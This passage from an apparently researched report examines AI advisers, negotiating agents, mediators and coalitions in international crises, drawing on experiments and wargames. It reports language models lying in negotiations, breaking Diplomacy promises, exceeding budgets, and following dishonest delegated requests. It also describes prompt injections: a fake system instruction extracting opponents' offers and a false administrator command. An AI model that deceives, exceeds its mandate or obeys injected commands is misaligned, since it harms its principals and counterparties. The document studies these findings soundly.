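People are more likely to defer to a machine when the task is hard, time is short and they doubt their own ability. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors of over-reliance when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. People are more likely to reject a machine when they trust themselves, know nothing about AI, have seen the system fail or think the stakes are high. A president in a crisis may have little time and an unfamiliar problem, but also very high stakes and a great deal of self-confidence, so it is hard to say whether relying on the machine too much or too little is more likely.

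Ignoring an AI adviser can raise or lower the risk of war. In the earlier model, the adviser is right 80 per cent of the time. A leader who ignores half of its reports raises the risk of war from 8 to 24 per cent if the probability that B is tough is 0.4, but lowers it from 12 to 6 per cent if that probability is 0.6.

Automation bias is dangerous when the leader already has strong evidence. Suppose A has good reason to believe that B is tough with probability 0.9. If the adviser then reports "weak", the probability falls only to about 0.69, so A should still make the safe demand of 0.7 and avoid war. A leader who takes the adviser's reports at face value demands 0.9 whenever it reports "weak", and goes to war 18 per cent of the time.

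The aircraft experiments probably make it too easy to avoid this mistake. Participants had a guide to compare with the picture, at least in the easier rounds, but a leader has no guide to how much a rival will concede. The AI also gave its answer without reasons. A language model gives reasons, which may help an official spot a weak argument but may also make a wrong answer more convincing.

### An adviser in the room

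An official who gets AI advice in a meeting also has to consider what everyone else there thinks of it. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop on a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, run by the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington. The organisers offered technology and regional experts a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military options and explain their likely results. The experts immediately wanted to know more about how the system worked, and they also wanted to compare its recommendations with the views of the people around the table.

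All this takes time, so an AI adviser could slow a decision down, although the usual worry is that AI will speed decisions up in a crisis. False information could slow it further. Participants in the workshop considered a fake video of Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president, which might create public pressure for a tougher American response before anyone showed it was fake.

Chivvis and Kavanagh think an AI adviser could challenge a group's assumptions by proposing options that nobody had considered. It could also make a group conform, since an analyst may hesitate to contradict a system that everyone else believes. One expert compared using such a system to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh add that the richest departments would probably build the best systems, which could give the Defense Department more influence relative to the State Department in a crisis.

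These are sensible conjectures from a workshop discussion that had no comparison group. The assistant was imaginary, so the experts never had to act on a real recommendation. A more direct test would give some teams of officials a working AI adviser and others none, then compare the deals they reached and how often they fought. No study here does this, but it looks feasible. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), the previous section's comparison of language models with national security experts, teams of experts advised an American president during a crisis with China. The researchers randomly varied what each team knew about the accuracy of a new AI-enabled weapon and the training of its crew.

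Such a test should also last longer than an afternoon. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the whole survey, but a foreign minister might use the same adviser for years. If the adviser were nearly always right, the minister could gradually stop checking its advice, and a short experiment would not detect that change.

### Blame for a machine's mistake

Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, ran survey experiments on how AI affects military decisions. According to Chivvis and Kavanagh, participants were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed Americans than when only a human operator was involved. The Cato Institute's *Perceptions of AI and Crisis Decision Making*, a summary of a talk by Lin-Greenberg, describes the participants as American national security practitioners and says that friendly forces' use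 of AI also affected their decisions.

This result suggests that a government's attempt to calm a crisis by blaming a malfunction could backfire. The practitioners were less forgiving of the machine even though they knew that the deaths were accidental.

Chivvis and Kavanagh suggest that people tend to see a rival's actions as more intentional than they are, and that overconfidence in AI makes this worse because people assume that a machine did what its designers wanted. The practitioners may instead have understood that it was an accident and wanted to punish the decision to use such a weapon. If they mistook the accident for an intentional act, a rival could reduce the danger by proving that the system had failed. If they wanted to punish the decision, that proof might increase the danger by confirming that the rival had deployed an unreliable weapon.

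### A nuclear threat handed to a computer

A state might also put a machine in charge of a threat to make it harder to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether people facing such a threat would find it more believable. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

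In one version, people remain in control of the launch. In the other, Putin announces that Russia's AI systems will launch automatically if its early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirms that Putin has given the order. In the automated version, it also confirms that the system is switched on.

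Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line. They also said whether they would support Britain crossing it with its allies, and how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO did not cross it. Schwartz and Horowitz registered their hypotheses in advance and ran the experiment on two samples of the British public and one of members of parliament (MPs). The table gives the effect of automating the threat.

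| Sample | Expected chance that Russia carries out the threat | Support for crossing Russia's line | Expected chance of a nuclear accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No clear difference | 9 points lower | No clear difference |

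The first experiment used the strongest wording, which stressed that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Twenty per cent of participants strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 11 per cent when it was not. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped the sentence about the computer from the later experiments because people might be able to override a real system. In those experiments, the public still found the automated threat more believable but was no longer clearly more willing to give in.

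Even in the first experiment, between 42 and 47 per cent of participants supported crossing the line under either threat. This is surprising if we take their estimates literally. If the harm from nuclear war were five times the value of the prize, as in the earlier example, a 12-point rise in the risk would justify conceding another 0.6 of the prize. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that NATO's promise to defend Estonia kept support high, and that some participants thought Russia was bluffing.

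### Why the MPs backed down

The MPs' answers are harder to explain, because they put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack at about 39 per cent whether or not a machine controlled the launch, yet they were less willing to defy the automated threat. In Schelling's theory, automating a threat could make it more effective because the target thinks it more likely to be carried out or because the target fears an accident, but the MPs' answers don't clearly support either explanation.

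One explanation from Schwartz and Horowitz is that the MPs were less sure of their estimate for the automated system, which was unfamiliar and which nobody could reason with. This uncertainty may have led some of them to avoid the worst outcome. Another is that the MPs expected voters to forgive a retreat more easily if they could point to an unprecedented danger. If the second explanation is right, an automated threat could help the threatened side accept a deal by giving its leaders an excuse.

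The result may also be partly luck. If automation had no effect, a difference as statistically strong as this one would appear on at least one of the three questions about 6 per cent of the time. Each MP also read both versions, which may have led them to think the automation was supposed to matter, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that supports this design.

Experiments on the public may not predict how elites respond to automated threats. Schwartz and Horowitz cite an analysis of 162 pairs of experiments in which elites generally responded as the public did. But in their own experiments, the public found the automated threat more credible and the MPs did not, and credibility is what matters most for hand-tying. Most MPs are not experts on nuclear weapons either, and none of them would make the decision alone.

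### When automation would help the threatener

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes the advantage as holding "in a limited set of circumstances". The most demanding of these is proof that the system is on. Participants had that proof, because they read that their own side's intelligence had confirmed it. A real government would have to decide whether to believe that the system was on, and the threatener would have every reason to pretend that it was. Schwartz and Horowitz think that even an uncertain claim might add some credibility, but they did not test this.

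Russia is also an unusually plausible country to make an automated nuclear threat. Its Soviet predecessor built the "dead hand", and Russian officials have repeatedly made nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine. Those threats could make an automated one more believable, or less believable because Russia has not carried them out. A country without this history might find it harder to convince others that it had given up control.

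The experiments provide little evidence about whether a leader would want to make an automated threat. The threatener would also bear the risk of an accident, and could no longer change course if the other side proved willing to fight. The threat may have political drawbacks too. The 2025 version compares the automated threat with a vaguer warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. Among the public, the automated threat increased fear of Russia and support for military spending, and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. In the first public experiment, it had no such effect compared with an equally explicit threat under human control, so most of these effects may come from threatening nuclear war, whether or not the threat is automated.

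### A rival whose AI is unknown

Participants in those experiments knew exactly what Russia's machine would do, but some players in the CSIS games had to respond without knowing how far the rival used AI. The players advised Green State, whose treaty ally was in a territorial dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. The organisers randomly assigned them to two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that only one group's included an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities.

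In the opening round, uncertainty about AI made no statistically significant difference to how strongly the groups escalated. Both combined diplomacy with economic, military and other measures. The uninformed group did seem to probe more. About 60 per cent of its choices were at the third of six levels of escalation, compared with 36 per cent in the informed group, which chose the mildest level more often.

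The groups diverged in the third round, after Purple had launched large conventional strikes on both Green and its ally. Players who knew about Purple's AI responded with limited strikes, while those who did not know chose a stronger conventional attack, hoping to end the crisis by "escalating to de-escalate". The groups did not differ significantly in their estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation.

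The difference in the third round fits Ma and Biran's model and the earlier advice that a government with a good AI system should want rivals to know about it, but the evidence is slight. CSIS reports six main comparisons between the groups, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold there is roughly a one in four chance that at least one would look significant by luck. The 29 players also discussed the crisis with others in their group, so one persuasive person could have changed several answers. The informed players apparently learned that the two countries' AI capabilities were balanced, so they may have been reassured by the balance rather than by having the information.

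Purple also followed a script and escalated whatever the players did, so the game shows which response they chose but not whether the stronger one would have led to a wider war. Some players worried that an attack on Purple's communications would leave its AI systems with outdated information and so worsen their advice to its leaders, but the script could not test this.

The experts in Carnegie's workshop considered intelligence that China had removed people from part of its decision-making, perhaps to commit itself to escalation, and found China's next moves very hard to interpret. A risky move could reflect a decision by Chinese leaders, the design of the system or a fault in it. A state that automates one threat to make it credible may therefore make all its other signals harder to read, including an offer to settle.

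### An AI that plays the rival

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports on a wargame that George Mason University's National Security Institute held in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries played against Russia, which was controlled by an AI model. The institute calls the model "ChatGPT 4.0", which was an older model even then. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort anchored in Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard. The officers had 30 minutes in each turn to agree on a joint response by majority.

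When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI responded with armed coast guard vessels, a protest to the UN Security Council and a ban on exports of Arctic crude oil. It also proposed staging video to make the boarding look like aggression, and underwater operations that Russia could deny. Some officers wanted to keep up the pressure, while others feared losing the argument in public. Participants and outside experts on Russia found this mixture of pressure and ambiguity realistic.

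The experts found the AI's restraint less realistic. The AI never made a direct nuclear threat, and they thought it was more logical and measured than the Kremlin. The instructions probably explain much of the difference from Payne's models, since the institute's scoring rule penalised escalation and his rules rewarded it.

The AI also made factual errors that got through a light review by the game's organisers. It cited a 1974 convention on safety at sea to justify a "Scientific Safety Zone", but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention does not provide for such zones. It also offered Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not export to Poland. An official with relevant specialist knowledge can catch such mistakes, but a small delegation may not include one.

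The institute did not run the same crisis with people playing Russia, so nobody can say whether the AI was a better or worse stand-in than a human team. Officers who train against such an opponent may learn to expect a patient rival that always stops short of war. In a real crisis, they could advise their governments to hold out for terms that Russia would fight to avoid.

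## Experiments in which AI systems negotiate for someone

Unlike an AI system that plays the rival in a wargame, one that negotiates within a mandate can seriously harm its principal by making mistakes, because the principal has to accept whatever it agrees to. Governments have not said that they use AI in this way, but companies do. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) lists Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone among the companies whose AI agents make deals with suppliers.

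Most of the experiments involve buyers and sellers, who can usually go to court over a broken contract and who lose only a sale if they fail to agree. States have no such court and may fight if they can't agree.

### Agents that bargain with each other

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over quantity and payment, and only the buyer knew how well the product would sell. The agents reached a deal in 98.9 per cent of cases and captured 95.4 per cent of the largest possible joint gain. However, they took about three rounds on average, while ideally rational bargainers would have needed 1.25. When delay was costly, it reduced the possible gain by between 21 and 34 per cent.

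The high rate of agreement is encouraging, because private information is one of the main reasons bargaining between states fails. But Liang and Xu told both agents how to calculate each side's payoff and how likely each level of demand was. In the running example, A's agent would have to know how likely B is to be tough or weak and exactly what war would cost each type, which no foreign ministry knows.

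The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle tier and none for the strongest. A company can catch these mistakes with software that checks the profit before anyone signs. A government could run a similar check only if it knew what war was worth to it, and it can only estimate that.

When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the split between buyer and seller depended heavily on which company supplied the model. The buyer got 40 per cent of the gains on average with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. Two states with the same supplier might therefore get a lopsided deal even though neither has the better negotiator. In bargaining between states, one side often wants to change the status quo while the other defends it. A model might favour one of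 these roles, just as some models favoured buyers or sellers, but nobody seems to have measured whether it does.

Deals are much rarer when models play war games. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a two-player war game, models accepted one of 14 peace proposals and three of 46 ceasefire proposals. The scoring explains much of this. Peace gives each side one point and victory gives three, so if defeat gives none, two evenly matched sides each expect 1.5 points from fighting on. Peace therefore destroys a third of the points in this game, whereas war destroys a fifth of the prize in the running example. The ceasefires also offered only partial protection, since they banned conventional attacks for three turns but still allowed a nuclear launch at an extra cost.

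Some models now negotiate better than trained people, at least in a classroom exercise. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, had 23 pairs of business students negotiate a job offer with several issues to trade off, then had pairs of identical models do the same. The students captured 87 per cent of the possible joint gain on average, GPT-5 captured 96 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 captured 80 per cent. With added software that kept track of the other side's preferences and planned each round, Claude reached 90 per cent, while GPT-5's result hardly changed. However, everyone in the exercise had a formula for what each term was worth to them, which a minister weighing a fishing quota against a naval base would not have.

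Knowing more about the other side may also help an agent less than game theory implies. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some agents what their opponents valued. The agents described these preferences accurately in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals, and the opening offers largely determined the result. An agent like this advising A might know that B is weak and still not demand 0.9. A would gain less from good intelligence but would avoid some of the wars that bad intelligence causes. Opening offers are riskier for governments than for companies, because a leader who publicly demands 0.8 may lose political support by settling for 0.6.

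### What the instructions change

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, kept the model fixed and varied the instructions. People from dozens of countries competed by writing prompts for negotiating agents, which then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations, some over a single price and others over contracts with several issues. A language model rated each prompt from 0 to 100 on warmth (friendliness and empathy) and on dominance (assertiveness and a focus on winning).

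Warm agents reached more deals and did better on all the main measures. Dominant agents were no more likely to reach a deal. They won more when they did, but created less value for the two sides together. Long conversations, which were typical of dominant agents, often ended without agreement. One agent, called "The Art of the Deal", was told to use ruthless tactics, but other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to win much for itself.

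A state could still profit from a dominant agent, even though walking away is much worse for states. Suppose A's ordinary agent always reaches a deal worth 0.6 to A. A dominant agent gets 0.65 when it reaches a deal, but when it fails, the result is a war worth 0.5 to A. A does better on average with the dominant agent if fewer than a third of its disputes end in war.

The competition does not prove that warmth caused the better results, since people who wrote warm prompts may also have written prompts that were better in other ways. The ranking also rewarded agents for leaving the other side satisfied. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes a cleaner test, in which otherwise identical agents are given different degrees of warmth and dominance. This would be hard to do with people, who interpret the same instructions differently and adjust their behaviour to their opponents.

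Warmth could also work less well between states that meet repeatedly. According to MIT Sloan, an agent called "Therapist 2.0" did well in a competition with instructions to build rapport and then use what it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. Each negotiation there was a single encounter. A foreign ministry would keep the transcripts, and its diplomats might trust a friendly agent less the second time.

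Instructions about patience had an even larger effect on who gained in Liang and Xu's experiment. Each prompt stated how much the agent should mind delay, and this setting accounted for 90 per cent of the explained variation in how the gains were divided. A principal in a hurry can tell its agent to act patiently, a form of strategic delegation that requires only editing a sentence. But each agent in the experiment also had access to the other's patience setting. As with other secret mandates, A would probably gain little from the instruction if B could not see it.

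A tough tone seems to matter less than what the agent asks for. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents trade their belongings with one another. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost all the difference came from the higher asking prices they had set. Buyers who asked for it did not pay less. This fits the finding by Cosentino and colleagues that opening offers largely decide the outcome, although friendly trading among coworkers is a poor model of a territorial dispute.

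### What delegating does to the principal

Delegating a task to a machine can also change what people are willing to ask for. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people report the results of die rolls and paid them more for higher numbers. About 95 per cent of those who reported their own rolls were honest, compared with 12 to 16 per cent of those who had a machine report for them and only chose how far it should favour profit over accuracy. In further experiments with written instructions, language models carried out fully dishonest requests far more often than human agents did.

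De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human cooperation when acting through autonomous machines*, found that delegating to a machine can make people more cooperative. Participants chose between their own comfort and the environment. Those who programmed a self-driving car in advance cooperated more than those who decided while driving, because they focused less on the immediate reward.

These findings may be compatible, because the experiments changed different things. The people programming a car decided earlier than the drivers, but they still had to say exactly what the car should do. The people with the profit setting could get a lie without asking for one. Delegation may therefore encourage cooperation when people must decide in advance, and dishonesty when they can give vague instructions.

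The form of a mandate could matter for the same reason. If a minister tells an agent to "get the best terms", the agent might lie about the size of the fishing fleet without being ordered to. If the minister instead specifies what the agent may offer and claim on each issue, the minister would have to order the lie explicitly. Making these decisions a month ahead might also lead the minister to be more generous than in the last hour of talks. Neither experiment tested officials, though, and some may consider deceiving a rival part of their job.

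Zhu, Cui and colleagues report that some models lie often in business exercises, at rates of about 40 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, 34 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 32 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. xAI's models lied much less often. A lie may help in a single sale, but neighbouring states will negotiate again. Once state A has caught state B's agent lying, A may ignore the agent even when it truthfully warns that B will fight.

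### AI as a go-between

An AI system can also work for both sides at once. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built one such system, the "Habermas Machine", and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Small groups of people in Britain wrote their opinions on political questions. The system drafted a statement that the whole group might endorse, the members criticised the draft, and the system revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

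In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) worked with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. They combined language models with a ranking method that favours statements with support on both sides. At least 84 per cent of participants on each side agreed with the final statements, which included joint demands to world leaders.

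This is impressive in the middle of a war, but peacebuilders are the people most likely to agree, and signing a statement did not require anyone to give up territory. A case study also cannot show how far the participants would have got without AI. The method seems most useful for finding terms that negotiators could later propose.

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compares AI mediators with human ones more directly. People playing sellers argued with a buyer over a purchase, with no mediator, an AI mediator based on GPT-5, or a human mediator crowdsourced online. An AI system always played the buyer, so the experiment can show how mediation affects the emotions of only one person in each dispute. An experienced diplomat might do much better than the crowdsourced mediators.

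*SoCRATES* (2026) comes closer to diplomacy by testing AI mediators on invented disputes modelled on real conflicts. A language model researches a conflict, then writes a scenario with similar imbalances of power but fictional names. This should make it harder for a mediator to copy what happened in history, as the model playing France seemed to do when it kept invading Russia.

Besides finding good wording, mediators between states may tell one side how determined the other is. Kydd (2003) argued in *Which Side Are You On?* that a mediator who cares only about peace will not be believed. Suppose a mediator knows whether B is tough, but A knows only that the probability is 0.4 and so plans to demand 0.9. A mediator who only wants to prevent war will always say that B is tough, because A would make the safe demand of 0.7 if it believed the claim. A knows the mediator would say this either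 way, so it still demands 0.9, and the chance of war remains 40 per cent.

A mediator who shares A's interests has no reason to lie to A. If B is weak, the mediator wants A to get 0.9 and recommends that. If B is tough, the mediator wants A to avoid a war worth only 0.5 to A and recommends 0.7. A can believe the mediator in either case, so there is no war. In Kydd's account, a mediator on A's side is therefore best able to persuade A to make a concession.

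This argument depends on the mediator's preferences, so it applies to a machine as much as to a person. A developer that trains an AI mediator to produce as many agreements as possible will build the kind that Kydd thinks nobody will believe. But a developer could instead train a system only to report accurately, with no preference between peace and war, which is rare among human mediators.

A would still need evidence that the system had been trained this way, which raises the inspection problems described earlier. The system would also need a source of information about B. If it relied on B for files, a weak B would supply ones that made it look tough. A powerful third state may have its own intelligence on B, but A would then have to consider that state's motives.

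Kydd's argument is much less of a problem for the Habermas Machine or the Israeli and Palestinian statements. Participants could read a draft and decide whether they liked it without having to trust the system about the other side. An AI go-between is therefore more promising for drafting proposals than for giving warnings.

### Negotiators of unequal ability

In *Project Deal*, people whose agents used a weaker model got worse deals and mostly failed to notice. In two of the four runs, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. People rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

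A government would find such a disadvantage even harder to notice, because it conducts each negotiation only once and never sees what a better agent would have achieved. It could compare agents in rehearsals, but a general ranking of models would be a poor substitute for those rehearsals. In Liang and Xu's experiment, Alibaba's best model was highly capable but kept only 27 per cent of the gains when it sold to the best models of other companies.

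The loss might still be modest. In the running example, the gains from avoiding war are 0.2 in total. An agent that won only 27 per cent of them for A would settle at about 0.55, whereas an even split would give A 0.6. The loss of about 0.05 is half of what A would lose by fighting instead of accepting the even split.

An agent that gives away secrets or ignores its limits can do more damage. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), older models bargained over cars, electronics and houses. When a weaker model sold to a strong one, the price was on average 9.5 per cent lower than between two strong models, and profit would have fallen by a larger percentage. Weaker buyers paid about 2 per cent more. Some buyers revealed their budget when asked and then paid more than the listed price. The model that exceeded its budget most often did so in almost 12 per cent of cases.

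Stronger models can leak secrets too if an opponent tricks them. In the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, one agent sent its opponents a message disguised as a system instruction, telling them to list three offers, ending with their best and final one, and promising that the answers would stay hidden. This agent won more for itself than any other, although its opponents rated the experience among the worst in the competition. If B used the same trick to learn A's minimum, it could offer only that, just as it could if it had stolen A's files.

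A's ministry could protect itself by telling the agent that its minimum is 0.58. A tighter limit might also make the agent bargain harder. Zhu, Sun and colleagues found that buyers with large budgets settled early and won discounts almost nine percentage points smaller than those won by buyers with the smallest budgets. But the agent would then refuse any share between 0.5 and 0.58, which A would prefer to fighting, so officials would have to be ready to change the mandate before the talks collapsed.

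A weak negotiator could also mislead a rival about the state it represents. Suppose A's agent mistakenly accepts 0.4. B may conclude that war would cost A at least 0.2, and offer 0.4 again in the next dispute. If A's leader negotiates this time and knows that war is worth 0.5 to A, the two states may fight because of the agent's earlier mistake.

The experiments with buyers and sellers do not measure this risk, because a principal in them cannot repudiate a bad deal and then bargain again with the same opponent. *TradeWar* (2026) is closer in subject because it simulates trade negotiations, but according to its ethics statement, the simulation is stylised and not meant to predict or guide real policy. Researchers could have agents bargain over a prize like the one in the running example, with a costly war if they fail and no court to enforce the deal, and then repeat the dispute with a weaker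 model on one side.

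## Coalitions and alliances among states with AI advisers

A buyer in a negotiation experiment has to deal with the seller or go without, but a state can often threaten to make a deal with another state. When only two states bargain, they can choose from a range of divisions that both prefer to war. When three states bargain, any division may give some of them a reason to abandon it for a different deal.

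### Three states and one prize

Suppose A, B and C want a prize worth 1, and any two of them can settle the division by majority. A and B agree to take 0.5 each, which leaves C with nothing. C then offers B 0.6 and keeps 0.4, so B and C both gain. A can respond in the same way, and so can whoever loses next:

| Deal | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B agree | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C wins over B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
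| A wins over C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B wins over A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

Every other division has the same problem. Two states that abandon a deal can take whatever the third was getting and share it, so a pair gains the most by leaving out the state with the largest share. One of the three must have at least a third of the prize, so some pair can always gain at least a third by voting again. Game theorists say such a game has an empty core.

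Real coalitions do last, so something other than the division must hold them together, possibly the losses from delay. Suppose two states that change partners lose 0.4 between them in a new round of talks. An equal split among all three is then stable, because no pair can together gain more than 0.33 by abandoning it. The deal between A and B is not stable, because B and C could together gain 0.5. A treaty could protect that deal, but only if B would lose at least 0.5 by leaving, since C could offer B almost the whole prize.

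Habit and foresight also help keep a coalition together. If B accepts C's offer of 0.6, A may then win over C and leave B with nothing, so B may prefer to stay with A for 0.5. The losing state also has to accept the vote. If C could expect 0.1 from a war, A and B would need to leave it at least that much.

### Would AI advisers unsettle coalitions?

Nobody has tested how AI advisers affect coalitions between governments, but the example suggests that they could make coalitions either less or more stable. An adviser that finds attractive counter-offers within minutes makes it easier to change partners. If it reduced the loss from changing partners in the example from 0.4 to 0.2, even the equal split would be unstable. An adviser that also predicted the replies to those counter-offers might make the coalition more stable, by warning B that accepting 0.6 today could leave it with nothing next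 month.

A little evidence suggests that careful analysis makes coalitions more stable. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes 2,400 episodes in which language models formed coalitions. A prompt that guided the models through a five-step evaluation made the coalitions more stable. However, the episodes resembled workers choosing project teams, where a good choice can suit everyone, whereas in the three-state example one state's gain is always another's loss.

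AI delegates that can bind their governments would make coalitions last by removing the option to leave. If A's and B's systems commit to each other as soon as talks open, C gets nothing, however generous its offers. Each state therefore has a reason to commit before it has compared partners, as in the commitment races described earlier. The resulting coalitions might be stable but exclude whichever state had the slowest system, and it would be hard to change the agreement to include that state later if it prepared to fight.

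A third state may also make war more likely simply because it could start one. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four language models play a game in which each player attacked or did nothing in each period. War broke out in 65 per cent of two-player games and 81 per cent of three-player games. Chupilkin links the rise to uncertainty and the fear of being attacked first. But if players attacked independently and equally often, adding a third would by itself raise the rate from 65 to about 79 per cent, so fear may have added little. Players could not form alliances because they could not choose whom to attack or help.

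### Alliances in the game of Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy allows alliances, and AI researchers have used it for years. Seven players compete for a majority of 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves simultaneously, and their promises are not binding. Players need each other's support to advance, but only one can win outright, so allies are also future opponents.

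In 2022 Meta's CICERO played the board game Diplomacy at a human level by combining a language model with a separate system for planning moves. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites a later analysis that attributed CICERO's success mainly to better strategy rather than better communication. In 2023 researchers introduced Welfare Diplomacy, a variant built to measure how well language models cooperate.

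Some versions of the board game Diplomacy ban messages, so players have to infer each other's intentions from their moves. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that Diplodocus, an AI system built to play without messages, repeatedly found strategies that experienced players would usually avoid, such as playing Germany, traditionally a land power, as a naval power early in the game. A government that followed similarly unconventional advice from an AI might become stronger but confuse allies trying to work out what it wanted.

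CICERO needed extensive training on games played by people. Duffy and colleagues built software that lets ordinary language models play and exchange messages without special training. They tracked the promises of four models over eight games each. The model under study always played France, and two separate AI judges identified its promises and checked them against its next moves. The table shows how many promises of each type each model broke.

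| Model | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To join an attack | To support the other's forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

Duffy and colleagues think the models acted strategically, keeping the promises that were easy to keep and breaking those that would have limited their freedom most. The pattern could also reflect a difference in difficulty, because a model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but to support an ally it must give the right order at the right moment. The judges counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and the game rejected as invalid between 6 and 14 per cent of orders from the models in the main tests. Some of the apparent betrayal may therefore be incompetence. Both would harm an ally under attack,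 but better models would correct only the incompetence.

Alliances may also have restrained a strong player. OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points when players could not talk. When they could, its lead was only 0.65 points, a difference that could easily be luck. Scores in the main test ranged from about 29 to 41. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with other players made it reluctant to take their territory, but the same numbers would appear if talking helped Kimi K2 more. A model's relations with its rivals usually worsened as its army grew, which fits the three-state example, where the state with the most is the best one to gang up on.

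Hostile coalitions were easy to disturb in one test. Duffy and colleagues gave Turkey a single round of messages to win over six hostile players. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A command that falsely claimed to come from an administrator worked in 31 per cent of attempts, and it shifted loyalties more than twice as far as the best ordinary method. The same small model ran all six hostile players, so a trick that worked on one could work on the others. A real coalition whose members all relied on one model might have the same weakness.

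Among people, building alliances seems to depend on concrete plans as well as rapport. In human games studied by Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, players who discussed specific moves tended to gain territory, with a correlation of 0.24. Building rapport had the next strongest correlation, at 0.20. Both correlations are weak, and players who are doing well may simply have more plans to discuss.

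### Newer models with human partners

A simpler game allows a direct comparison between people and newer models. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four players compete on a small map with four regions. Each player had a secret goal of conquering two of the regions. Players could make private deals but could not enforce them. Forty students and staff from one university played 82 games in total, with one person facing three AI opponents in each game.

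People won 41.5 per cent of their games. From the same starting positions, a mixed group of six models won 22 per cent on average, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone won about 45 per cent. People drove harder bargains than the models and rarely promised troops, making about 0.06 such promises per deal, compared with 0.38 for the average model.

According to the paper's abstract, humans are significantly less reliable partners than the models, but the results support this only for Gemini. People kept 65 per cent of their agreements, compared with 78 per cent for Gemini and 70 per cent for the average model. The difference between people and the average model could be due to chance. Judging by its private reasoning, Gemini also sent deceptive messages in 31 per cent of its negotiations, compared with 20 per cent for the average model. An ally's AI system could therefore keep most of its agreements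 and still mislead its partners.

The ability to form alliances greatly affected how often a model won. When O'Neill and colleagues barred a model from negotiating, its win rate fell from 22 to 12 per cent. A model told to deal with only one partner kept more of its agreements but won about 17 per cent of its games, though this drop could be due to chance. A model told to deceive when necessary won 33 per cent.

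Deception probably works less well between states than in these games, because states remember past betrayals and because the deceptive model's opponents had not been instructed to deceive. Only one player can win a conquest game, so every player eventually has a reason to turn on its allies. Members of a defensive alliance can all achieve their aim of not being attacked, so the games probably exaggerate how often states would desert each other.

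### Allies who read the same crisis differently

Unlike these players, real allies must get several governments to agree on one policy. NATO has high hopes that AI can help. CSIS's *Calibrating NATO’s Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* describes a 2024 promotional video in which the alliance presented AI as fundamental to "precise and timely decision-making". In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, Lin-Greenberg (2020) argues that AI could make allied decisions harder, mainly because of time, trust and data.

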